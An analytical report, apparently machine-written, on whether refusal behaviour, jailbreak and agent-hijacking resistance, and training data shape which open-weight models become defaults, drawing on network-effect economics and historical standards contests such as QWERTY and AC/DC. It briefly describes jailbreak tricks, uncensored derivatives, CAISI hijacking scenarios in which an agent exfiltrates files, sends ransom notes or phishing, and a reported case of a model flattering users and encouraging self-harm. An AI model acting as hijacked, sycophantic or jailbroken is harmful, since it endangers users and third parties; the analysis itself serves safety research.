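# Do safety properties influence which open-weight AI models become entrenched defaults?

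## Open-weight models, defaults and safety properties

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight language models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning Anthropic keeps the weights and sells access. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers hold back the training data and training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, points out.

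A few open-weight models have become defaults, meaning the models people use or build on unless they have a particular reason to choose another. Models differ in what they refuse to do, how well they resist misuse and what their developers trained them on. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether those differences affect which models become defaults, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from economic theory, older technologies, experiments on users and download counts.

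### Downloading, hosting and adapting

The most direct way to use an open-weight model is to download its files and run them on one's own hardware. Everything the user types can then stay on the premises, and the developer can't see how the model is used. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users pay a hosting company to run a copy of the weights on its servers and answer requests over the internet. To the user this feels much like a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same weights, and a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts or download the files.

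Users can also change the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derivative as a model made by taking another model's weights and training them further, quantizing them (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory) or merging them with those of other models. Copying only the architecture or the code does not count. A law firm might make a derivative by training a general model further on legal drafting, and someone else might then quantize the result to fit on a laptop. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models, traces 146 derivatives over five generations back to a single IBM model, Granite 3.1. A person using a fifth-generation model may not have chosen the base model or even know which one it is.

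Hugging Face is the main public library of open-weight models, with more than 3 million models according to its *Hub documentation*. OpenRouter is a paid service that gives developers access to models from many companies with one prepaid balance, according to Real Python's *open router* entry. Ollama is a program that downloads a model and runs it on a personal computer with one command.

### Four senses of "default"

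*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, describes "multiple eras of model defaults". Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes Qwen taking over from Llama as "the default models of choice". "Default" has several meanings in phrases like these, and it helps to distinguish them.

The default can mean the most downloaded model, which is Qwen, with over 900 million downloads by March 2026. But Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night therefore adds a download each night, while a company that downloads a model once and then serves a million customers adds only one in total.

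"Default" can mean the usual base for derivatives, which is also Qwen. Lambert and Brand measure this using a tag on each derivative's page that names its parent, so they miss derivatives that companies keep private. This sense matters a good deal for safety because derivatives can inherit flaws from their base model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that when many applications rely on a few base models, one unresolved flaw could make all of those applications fail together.

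A third meaning of "default" is the model that a tool or registry supplies when the user does not specify one. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, lists Qwen3-0.6B as the model that loads if the user does not name one. In Ollama, the user still chooses the model family, but a family name without a size loads the version labelled "latest" in the registry, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. In both cases, a few maintainers choose for users who do not. Presets presumably also raise download counts, since anyone who tries vLLM without naming a model downloads a copy of Qwen. It is hard to say how much of Qwen's lead comes from this, but its smallest models account for a large part of that lead.

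Finally, "default" can mean the standard model in research papers. In 2025, a series of papers on teaching models mathematics by reinforcement learning (training by reward) used Qwen2.5 for their experiments. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists these papers, including one that assigned rewards at random, and reports that the methods failed to transfer to Llama or to OLMo, another open family. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) used a single Qwen2.5 model and cautions that its conclusions may not hold for other models. Researchers also rely on foreign models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites a count by the magazine WIRED of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. More than 60 papers with US authors used Qwen, and more than 100 from Chinese institutions used Llama. Researchers have a decent reason to choose the model others use, since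 it makes their results comparable.

Whether a model has become a default, or stopped being one, depends on how its use is measured. By January 2026, Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by token share (the share of text processed on the platform), but it was still the base for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

### Safety properties and who pays for them

"Safety properties" here covers a model's refusal behaviour, its resistance to jailbreaking and agent hijacking, and the content of its training data. A weakness in any of these can harm the user, the company that deploys the model in a product, or third parties who never used it.

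| What goes wrong | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The model helps with a harmful request | Third parties |
| The model refuses a harmless request (over-refusal) | The user, and a deploying company whose customers give up |
| An outsider talks the model past its refusals (jailbreaking) | Third parties, and the company whose product it was |
| Hidden instructions take over an AI agent (agent hijacking) | The user and the deploying company, then third parties |
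| Training data gave the model dangerous abilities | Third parties |
| Filtering of training data removed useful abilities | The user |

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training tends to make them refuse some harmless ones too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. A model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill". Such errors are common enough that researchers have built several benchmarks to measure them. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes sets of safe prompts that look risky, with a score for how often a model rejects them. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones, though better training can reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

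To the person choosing a model, refusals range from worthless to annoying, even when they do a lot of good for other people. A programmer who is refused help with a frozen Python process loses time immediately, knows why, and can try another model in a minute. Someone who is refused help writing a scam email is also worse off, at least in their own view. That refusal benefits the person who would have received the email, who will never hear about it and had no say in the choice of model. Most users never ask for anything of the kind, so they don't see the model refuse such requests.

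Refusals sometimes protect the user, for example someone in distress. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is also publicly associated with whatever the chatbot produces. But developers do not automatically bear the harm to third parties. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI firms may even gain from releases that cause such harm, because the capabilities that attract legitimate customers also serve malicious ones.

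Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Known tricks include putting the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. The jailbreaker wants the answer, so the harm falls on other people. With open weights, training the refusals out altogether is easier than jailbreaking. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face. This complicates any argument that strict models drive users away, because someone who finds Llama too strict can download a derivative that refuses nothing, and the base model keeps its position.

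Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A company that starts from a base model with strong safeguards may therefore deploy a less safe product without knowing it. Casper and colleagues note that it is difficult to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong at the end of a long chain of derivative models. This difficulty gives everyone along the chain less reason to care about safety.

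Agent hijacking is different because the user is usually a victim. An AI agent carries out tasks such as reading email or booking travel, and it receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent may obey. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's tests of such attacks. In one scenario, the agent emails the user's five largest files to a stranger, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom note. In another, it sends a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day, extending the harm to third parties.

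Resistance to attack is the safety property a self-interested user has most reason to want, but users cannot easily tell whether a model has it. CAISI tested an agent running on a closed Claude model that had done well against known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who relied on the older test would have greatly underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

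The effects of training data are harder to undo than refusals, whether developers include the data or leave it out. A model trained on virology papers may be better able to help with dangerous biology, and an image generator trained on nudity can produce fake intimate pictures of real people. Developers can filter out such material before training. According to Casper and colleagues, this has worked best for whole fields of knowledge and less well for tendencies like toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. When filtering works, its effects last, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences that developers add later, though it may damage useful abilities. For a user who wants those abilities, filtering is worse than an over-cautious refusal, because they can easily remove a refusal but would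 have to train the missing knowledge into the model themselves.

### Selection and displacement

Safety properties could influence defaults in two ways. They could affect which model becomes a default (selection), and users could stop using a default after someone finds that it is less safe than they thought (displacement).

If safety influences selection, adoption should vary with safety among models of similar capability, size, price, licence and release date. Safety would be influencing selection whether stricter models consistently won or lost. The safety of the leading model alone is not enough to show this, because models differ in too many other ways. Lambert and Brand attribute the spread of Llama 3 to its permissive licence and its range of sizes, and they think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. The clearest evidence would come from a developer releasing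 two versions of one model that differ only in a safety property and letting users choose between them.

The evidence for displacement is a drop in a model's use after a flaw becomes public, provided the drop is larger than any among rivals and isn't explained by the arrival of a more capable model. Monthly downloads, token share and the share of new derivatives can all be used to measure this, but cumulative downloads can't because they never fall. A preset is easier to check because it either changes or it doesn't. If users move to a repaired version of the same model, the displacement is partial, since the flawed version is replaced but the model family keeps its place.

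Even this halfway outcome is uncertain for open-weight models. OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o problem by going back to an earlier version on its own servers, but it can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month. Hugging Face could take down a faulty model, but the copies already downloaded would keep running. Tse and colleagues observe that a corrected release helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. Displacing an open-weight default therefore depends on many developers separately deciding to switch, and they may not know there is a reason to.

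## What the economics of network effects predicts about safety

A developer considering leaving a default model has to guess what other developers will do. If the others stay, so do the tools, tutorials and derivatives, and the developer who leaves has to work without them. Economists developed theories of this problem in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and typewriters in mind. Those theories can treat a safety property as another feature that makes a product better or worse for the person choosing it. Their predictions then depend on who benefits from the safety property and whether users can see it.

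### Why popularity makes a model more useful

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as other people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways this can happen. A telephone is worth more when there are more people to call. A personal computer is worth more when many people own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it. A car is worth more when many garages can repair it, and a lack of such garages at first held back sales of foreign cars.

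The telephone effect hardly exists for open-weight models, since a company running Qwen can exchange documents with a company running Llama. The computer effect does exist, because a popular model attracts derivatives, quantized versions, tutorials and quick bug fixes in the programs that serve it. There is also something like the garage effect, because more engineers know a popular model's quirks and more hosts offer it. These effects matter most to people who build on a model, while someone who only sends questions to a hosted copy gains little from the model's derivatives.

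In Katz and Shapiro's model, a consumer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to that consumer on its own and v(y) is the value added by a network of y users. Consumers must choose before they know how large the network will become, so y is the size they expect, and Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which these expectations turn out to be correct. When rival products are incompatible, there can be several such outcomes, some with a single seller and some with many. If consumers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Katz and Shapiro think this may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers, since it already had a reputation as a market leader.

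Safety enters this model only through r, and only to the extent that the consumer cares about it. A developer with a strong reputation could therefore make its AI model the default through consumers' expectations alone, before anyone has tested which requests the AI model refuses.

### Arthur's model of how one product wins

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models the same kind of contest one choice at a time. It begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. The winner can't be predicted, and an event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide it.

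The full model has two technologies, A and B, and a long line of people who each pick one and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person considers both their own preference and how many people have already chosen each technology, because every earlier adopter makes a technology a little more attractive.

Suppose that A and B are open-weight models. One type of user prefers A by 5 units, the other prefers B by 5 units, and each earlier adopter of a model adds 0.1 units to its value. Each new user is equally likely to be either type, and at first everyone follows their own preference. If A ever gets more than 50 users ahead, its extra adopters add more than 5 units, which outweighs the preference of users who prefer B. From then on every new user chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse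 if B gets more than 50 ahead. One model eventually gets that far ahead, and since both need the same lead, each has a 50% chance.

Arthur calls this outcome lock-in. More generally, lock-in means users stay with a product because of its installed base or their switching costs, even if a rival is better. The installed base is the users, tools and derivatives already tied to the product, and a switching cost is whatever a user must spend or lose to move to another product.

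Now suppose A is the safer model and every user values its safety at 1 unit. A-types then prefer A by 6 units and B-types prefer B by only 4, so A needs a lead of 40 to win, while B needs a lead of 60. By a standard result about coin-tossing games, A's chance of reaching its lead first is the lead B needs divided by the sum of both leads, or 60/100.

If A also refuses some harmless requests, and this lowers its value to every user by 3 units, A is on balance 2 units less attractive than in the first case. It now needs a lead of 70, B needs only 30, and A's chance falls to 30%.

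| | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are equally safe | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Every user values A's safety at 1 unit | 40 | 60 | about 60% |
| A's refusals also cost every user 3 units | 70 | 30 | about 30% |

This calculation leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose each user of B causes 20 units of harm to strangers, for example through scam emails. A's chance is still 30%, because strangers don't choose the model. The harm would affect A's chance only if users bore some of it. A law that made B's users pay 2 units for the damage would restore even odds, provided it applied from the start.

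Small head starts also matter. Ten early adopters are worth 1 unit, the same as A's safety, so a rival that starts ten users ahead cancels A's advantage. If B starts 30 users ahead in the second case, A's chance drops from 60% to 30%. A developer who spends an extra month on safety testing could easily lose more users from the delay than it gains from the added safety.

The strength of the network effect doesn't change the odds in the table. If each adopter added 0.01 units instead of 0.1, all the required leads would be ten times larger, so their ratio would stay the same. The contest would last longer, with an average of around 250,000 choices instead of 2,500 in the evenly matched case.

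But a longer contest gives small differences in the number of supporters more time to affect the outcome. The odds above assume equal numbers of both types. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model, includes a formula for unequal numbers. Suppose A's refusals irritate one user in a hundred enough to turn them from an A-type into a B-type, so that 51% of arrivals now prefer B, with everything else as in the first row. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 12%. If each adopter added a full unit, so that a lead of about 5 decided the contest, the same change would reduce A's chance only to about 45%. So where network effects are weak, the outcome depends less on luck and more on what a slight majority of users want. That may be good or bad for safety, depending on whether users mostly notice the protection or the refusals.

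Once a winner has emerged, small incentives stop working. Suppose B wins in the third case and gets 1,000 users ahead. Its larger following is now worth 100 units, and even users who like A prefer it to B by only 3 units, so paying people 1 unit to use A would not change their choice. Arthur warns that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technology, while large ones will swing the whole market and drive out the dominant one. The better-known published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that lock-in can get worse if people try to predict what later adopters will choose.

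### Where the model fits open-weight models badly

Arthur assumes that the benefits of popularity keep growing. If they level off, two technologies can share the market indefinitely, as Arthur acknowledges. The benefits seem likely to level off for open-weight models, since the ten-thousandth derivative of Qwen adds very little for anyone choosing a base model. Several defaults could then coexist for different purposes. For example, hospitals and banks might continue to use a cautious model while hobbyists stay with a permissive one.

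Arthur's technologies also have no owners promoting them, whereas Qwen has Alibaba and Llama has Meta. Katz and Shapiro studied this difference in a 1986 paper on technology adoption. They define a sponsor as someone who owns the rights to a technology and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it. If neither of two competing technologies has a sponsor, the one that is better today has the advantage. If only one has a sponsor, the sponsored one has the advantage and may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage.

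A sponsor of a safer model could therefore buy an early lead, for instance by paying engineers to make the model work well in every popular tool. It would do so only if it expected to earn the money back. Open weights make this harder, because a company that lets anyone host its model gives up part of the income it would use to recover that spending. A sponsor also earns nothing when its model's refusals prevent scams, so it has no more reason to promote a safe model than an equally popular unsafe one.

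Arthur also assumes that people never switch technologies and that they know exactly what each one is worth to them. Both assumptions matter a lot for safety.

### Replacing an unsafe default

Suppose that everyone uses a model whose full network is worth 10 units to each user. A safer rival is worth 4 units more, and switching costs 3. If everyone moves together, they keep the network and each user gains 4 − 3 = 1. A user who moves alone also loses the 10 units from the network, and ends up 9 units worse off. So everyone waits, although all would gain by moving together. Economists call this excess inertia.

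The obstacle shrinks as people leave. If the network's value is proportional to its number of users, moving becomes worthwhile for everyone else once 45% have left. The difficulty is getting people to move before then.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this difficulty disappears if all users know that everyone would prefer the new product. Each can then switch, confident that the rest will follow. The difficulty returns when users are unsure of one another's preferences, because those who would gladly follow others may be unwilling to switch first. This is probably a worse problem for safety than for speed or price. Developers can agree fairly easily that a new model is twice as fast, but a published jailbreak may worry one company and not another.

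Even users who agree to switch can't all do so on the same day. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) consider a gradual transition, in which the first people to switch suffer most from being temporarily incompatible with everyone else. This can discourage switching, but they find that the market can also switch too readily, which they call excess momentum. Once a new standard takes hold, it strands the people who remain on the old one, and those who switch don't take this loss into account. Announcements can influence whether the market switches too slowly or too readily. For example, a developer whose model has a known flaw might keep its users by promising a repaired version next month.

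*Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) also identifies conditions in which markets rush into new, incompatible technologies. New AI models are released every few weeks, so such a rush seems at least as realistic as inertia. The danger would then be that users adopt a new default before anyone has had time to find its flaws. An unsafe model would not remain the default for long, but a series of untested models might follow it.

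So far the 4 extra units have all gone to users, as they might if the rival were better at resisting agent hijacking. Suppose instead that users get 1 unit and strangers get 3, because the rival mainly refuses to help scammers. If everyone switches together, each user now loses 2 units. Counting the strangers' gains, the switch would still be worth 1 unit per user, but users won't make it even if they can coordinate, because they prefer the unsafe model. A campaign to help them switch would be wasted unless it also gave them a reason to want to.

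Lock-in can also begin with a choice that was sensible at the time. Arthur's examples are the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, which engineers had good reasons to adopt but which later held people back. Similarly, a company might choose a model in 2024 to summarise its own documents, a task for which resistance to hijacking hardly matters. If the company connects the model to email two years later, the same weakness becomes dangerous, but by then the company's software depends on the model.

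### How compatibility changes the result

The outcome of the displacement example depends on how much of the old network's value a user can keep. If 95% carries over to the new model, a lone mover loses only 0.5 units of network value. The net gain is then 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so people can move without waiting for others. The break-even point is 90%. At 80%, a lone mover would be 1 unit worse off overall, but if users of each model can use the other's tools equally well, everyone else gains by moving once a quarter of users have moved.

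Katz and Shapiro (1985) find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it because it lets their customers use the large firm's network. If compatibility needs a common standard, the large firm can block it by refusing to agree. If a small firm can build an adapter by itself, the large firm has to fight it in other ways, such as in court. In a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and that new rivals may find it too hard to enter once an incompatible market has tipped to one firm.

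Open-weight developers can do little to block adapters, because anyone can inspect how an open model handles its input and write software that lets another model take its place. OpenRouter already works as a kind of adapter, since customers can try a different company's model without opening a new account. Most of a program's code will still work after the switch, though its prompts may need rewriting.

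Further training doesn't carry over, however, because adjustments to one base model's weights don't work in another. A law firm that has trained Llama on its legal drafts would have to repeat the training on Qwen and check the results again. For a user of a hosted model, the share of the network that carries over may well be above 90%. For the owner of a derivative model, that share is probably far lower, and the switching cost is higher. The same default could therefore be easy to displace among users of hosted models but very hard to displace among owners of derivatives.

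Compatibility lets users leave an unsafe default for a safer one, but also a safe default that refuses too much, so it is not in itself a safety measure. In Katz and Shapiro's model, full compatibility leaves only one possible outcome, so expectations no longer decide who wins. The outcome then depends on how much users like each product on its own, which for AI models includes their dislike of refusals.

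### Safety that users cannot see

George Akerlof, in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in 1973, explained what happens when buyers can't judge quality. In Akerlof's example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on the market gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

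Darby and Karni studied qualities that stay hidden even after the purchase. Buyers can see the colour of a coat in the shop, and they learn whether canned fish tastes good when they eat it. But a patient whose surgeon removes their appendix may never find out whether the operation was necessary. Darby and Karni called this a credence quality because the patient has to take it on trust.

Users notice over-refusal as soon as it happens. Resistance to hijacking is much harder to judge, even after using the model. A vulnerable agent that has never faced a good attack looks just like one that would withstand it, and a user may not notice even a successful attack if all it does is copy some files. The content of undisclosed training data is harder still to judge. Users can therefore see many of safety's drawbacks but very little of its benefit.

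Arthur's model shows how much this could matter. In the third case above, users valued A's safety at 1 unit and disliked its refusals by 3, which gave A a 30% chance of winning. If users can't tell that A is safer, only their dislike of its refusals affects their choice, and A's chance falls to 20%. Suppose A's resistance to hijacking is really worth 4 units to each user. If users knew this, A would be 1 unit ahead and would win about 60% of the time, but if they don't, its chance stays at 20%. A developer that expects this has little reason to spend money on the protection, so models end up with less of it than well-informed users would choose.

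Unlike the seller of a used car, who knows its faults, an AI developer may not know how its model will respond to attacks that nobody has invented yet. With open weights, outsiders can also test the model as thoroughly as the developer can. That should help, but testing is expensive and published results are free to read, so each company would rather let another one pay. Good tests can also mislead, as CAISI found when it designed new attacks for a model that had resisted the known ones.

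Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can solve the problem, since a seller who offers a guarantee loses money if the product is bad. Open-weight models rarely come with guarantees. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides no warranty. Brand names can still help, but only when people can trace a failure to the model that caused it, which is difficult after several generations of derivatives.

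Without better information, people may copy one another. Katz and Shapiro mention in a footnote that buyers can treat market share as a signal of quality. This is reasonable for a restaurant, where the earlier customers have tasted the food, but much less so for a model's resistance to hijacking, since millions of downloads might come from people who all assumed that somebody else had checked. A model could therefore gain a reputation for safety just because it is the default.

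### QWERTY and the case against lock-in

Most economists who believe in harmful lock-in point to the ordinary QWERTY keyboard, named after its first six letters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal bars that struck the paper kept jamming. The arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs soon appeared that had no bars to jam. One rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its main row that could spell over 70% of English words.

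In the late 1880s, the inventors of touch typing happened to develop it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s that layout had won. Rival manufacturers adopted it because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits.

David attributes the result to three conditions. The keyboard and the typist's skill were useful only together, each layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not undo their training. Open-weight models meet the first two, since a derivative depends on its base model and a popular base is cheaper to work with. The third is much weaker for them, because a derivative can be trained again, and the money and time this takes have been falling.

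David also reports that QWERTY was the wrong choice. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that the new layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Economists have applied the same idea to nuclear reactors, electricity supply and video recorders.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the story is mostly wrong. In their 1990 paper *The Fable of the Keys*, they pointed out that Dvorak had connections to the Navy tests and that a government study in 1956 found no good case for retraining. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, the market did not make a costly mistake. They also argue more generally that when all users would gain from moving to a better product, someone can use ownership and contracts to profit from organising the move. For example, the owner of the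 better product might offer it cheaply to the first customers and earn the money back later.

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in a laboratory whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found that this never happened. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck with one lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

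David had already given one reason why a profitable switch might not happen. An employer who pays to retrain a typist may lose the money if the typist takes the new skill to another job, and the wartime Navy, rather than an ordinary employer, tried the experiment. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) adds that retraining is not the main obstacle to switching. It describes someone who gave up on carrying a Dvorak keyboard around because it would have needed new drivers on every Windows computer. A recurring inconvenience can outweigh the benefits of a better layout, even one that is easy to learn. Developers who choose an unpopular model face a similar problem each time their serving software changes and nobody else has fixed the bugs.

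The argument over QWERTY's history continues. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, set out both sides at length. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to check claims about the layout's origins, and found strong support for David and Arthur. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article firmly established two misconceptions in many people's minds.

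QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products. It better supports the weaker claim that early accidents can decide between products of similar quality, and Arthur's model requires only that claim to give a safer AI model a 30% or 60% chance. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is strongest against the idea that users stay with a model they know is bad for them. If hijacking cost companies a lot of money and a safer model clearly prevented it, somebody would probably find a way to profit from helping them switch.

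This argument is much weaker where users can't see the difference between products. Players in laboratory markets normally know what each product pays them, but a company choosing an AI agent doesn't know how much it would gain from each one. Contracts between developers and users also don't help outsiders, such as a person who receives a scam email. That harm would continue even if there were no network effects and everyone could switch models for free.

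### Predictions to test

The theories disagree about how common lock-in is, but together they lead to some fairly specific expectations about open-weight models.

1. Among models of similar capability, size, price and licence, those that refuse more harmless requests should gain fewer users. Resistance to hijacking should have little or no effect on adoption, because users can't see it. If models that resist hijacking well consistently gain more users without any publicity about it, this account of hidden quality is wrong.

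2. Publishing clear test results should help models that protect their own users, and do much less for models that protect strangers. Refusing to write scam emails should start to attract companies only where the law or bad publicity makes them pay for the harm.

3. A safety difference should matter more in the first weeks after a release than when one model already has a large lead. The same flaw should cost a new model more of its potential users than it costs an established default.

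4. Users of hosted models should leave a flawed default sooner than owners of derivatives do. Token share should therefore fall before the share of new derivatives. Llama's decline followed this order, at least roughly, but capable rivals had arrived by then, so it says little about safety.

5. A changed preset should move more users than a public warning, because no user has to go first.

The most useful test compares how users respond to safety and to capability. If users stay with a default even when a clearly more capable model appears, lock-in is a good explanation for why they also ignore a safer one. If they leave within weeks for a small gain in capability but stay after a serious safety flaw becomes public, switching costs can't explain why they stay, so they either don't know about the flaw or don't mind it.

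## Historical standards contests in which safety or content was at stake

If the economic theories are right, buyers should reward safety that protects them and that they can see, and mostly ignore the rest. Three older contests give a rough check, because they are over and researchers have studied their outcomes. In the 1880s and 1890s, electricity companies fought over direct and alternating current, and argued openly about which was more likely to kill people. In the 1950s, nuclear engineers had several reactor designs to choose from, and some critics think the industry settled on a dangerous one. The video recorder contest of the 1970s involved no physical danger, but according to a popular story, Betamax lost because Sony kept pornography off it. This makes the contest the closest historical parallel to the idea that a model loses users by refusing too much.

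| | Electric current | Nuclear reactors | Video recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the risk | Mainly people near high-voltage wires | People near power stations, and the government, which covered part of the damage | Nobody physically; any harm from the films fell mostly on people other than the buyer |
| Could buyers see it? | Yes, newspapers reported it | Hardly, since few reactors had run for long | Yes, they could see which films were on sale |
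| Who chose | Utilities, city governments and investors | The US Navy and government agencies, then utilities | Manufacturers, then households and film shops |
| What settled it | The cost of sending power over distance, and converters | A head start paid for largely by the government | Alliances, factory capacity and playing time |

### Direct and alternating current

In 1882, Thomas Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York that supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (Millard, 1992), Edison chose this voltage because higher ones made his lamps unsteady and electric shocks more dangerous. The arc lamps that lit some streets ran at high voltages and often injured people, and Edison feared that one serious accident could put households off electricity. He also invented a fuse that cut off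 the current when something went wrong.

The low voltage made electricity expensive to transmit. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current. Because the heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, the same wire then wastes a hundredth as much. At 110 volts, Edison needed so much copper that supplying anyone more than a mile away was uneconomic, and the price of copper doubled between 1886 and 1888.

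Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, solved this problem because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. George Westinghouse's company installed its first such system in Buffalo in 1886. The dangerous voltages were mostly in the wires leading to the customer, so much of the risk fell on people who worked on those wires or walked under them.

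In June 1888, Edison began killing dogs with alternating current in front of reporters to warn that it was dangerous. He told one reporter that the current would kill a man "in the ten-thousandth part of a second", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse*. His staff also killed calves and horses, and their experiments influenced a commission looking for a new method of execution. In August 1890, New York used alternating current to execute William Kemmler.

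Essig reports in *Edison and the Electric Chair* that Edison's rival Westinghouse believed he was using safety as an excuse to get regulators to take away the advantage of alternating current. The evidence about Edison's motives is mixed. His company was losing customers when he began his campaign against alternating current, but he had chosen a low voltage years before Westinghouse became a competitor. Essig also points out that Edison's company had bought the American rights to a good European alternating-current system in 1886, so it had other ways to compete. Whatever Edison's motives, buyers could easily dismiss a competitor's warning, even though high voltages were dangerous. An AI developer that publishes flaws in a rival's model would face the same suspicion.

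The campaign did have some effect. Millard finds that fear of shocks led to strict regulation, which slowed the spread of alternating current in North America and stopped it in Britain. But it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to safety. Local politicians also resisted large power stations because they wanted to keep control of their own small ones, and alternating-current motors were at first worse than direct-current ones at driving trams and lifts.

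Edison had more success with regulators than with buyers. A utility that wanted to supply a whole city could save a lot of money with alternating current, while largely other people faced the extra danger. Edison's own side soon gave up the argument. In 1892, financiers merged his companies into General Electric, which quickly started making alternating-current equipment. In 1893, the company developing Niagara Falls also chose alternating current.

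Direct current nevertheless remained common until at least 1914. Trams ran on it, aluminium producers needed it, and city centres were full of equipment built for it. The rotary converter, a machine that combines an alternating-current motor with a direct-current generator, allowed both systems to grow together. Charles Bradley invented it in 1887 (Wise, 2024, *The Old GE, 1886-1986*).

With converters, a utility could build one large alternating-current station outside a city and feed the old direct-current networks from it. The small stations in the centre then converted the current, and customers kept their motors. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call such a device a gateway technology because it connects otherwise incompatible systems. They argue that the converter helped alternating current expand and eventually drive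 out direct current.

This fits the theory that compatibility makes it easier to leave a default, since nobody had to wait for others to switch. But the converter helped the system with the worse safety record, because that system was cheaper. Adapters between AI models could likewise speed up a switch to a cheaper but less safe model.

### Light-water nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat. It needs a coolant to carry the heat away, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Britain and France built reactors with a graphite moderator and gas cooling. Other engineers worked on cooling with liquid sodium.

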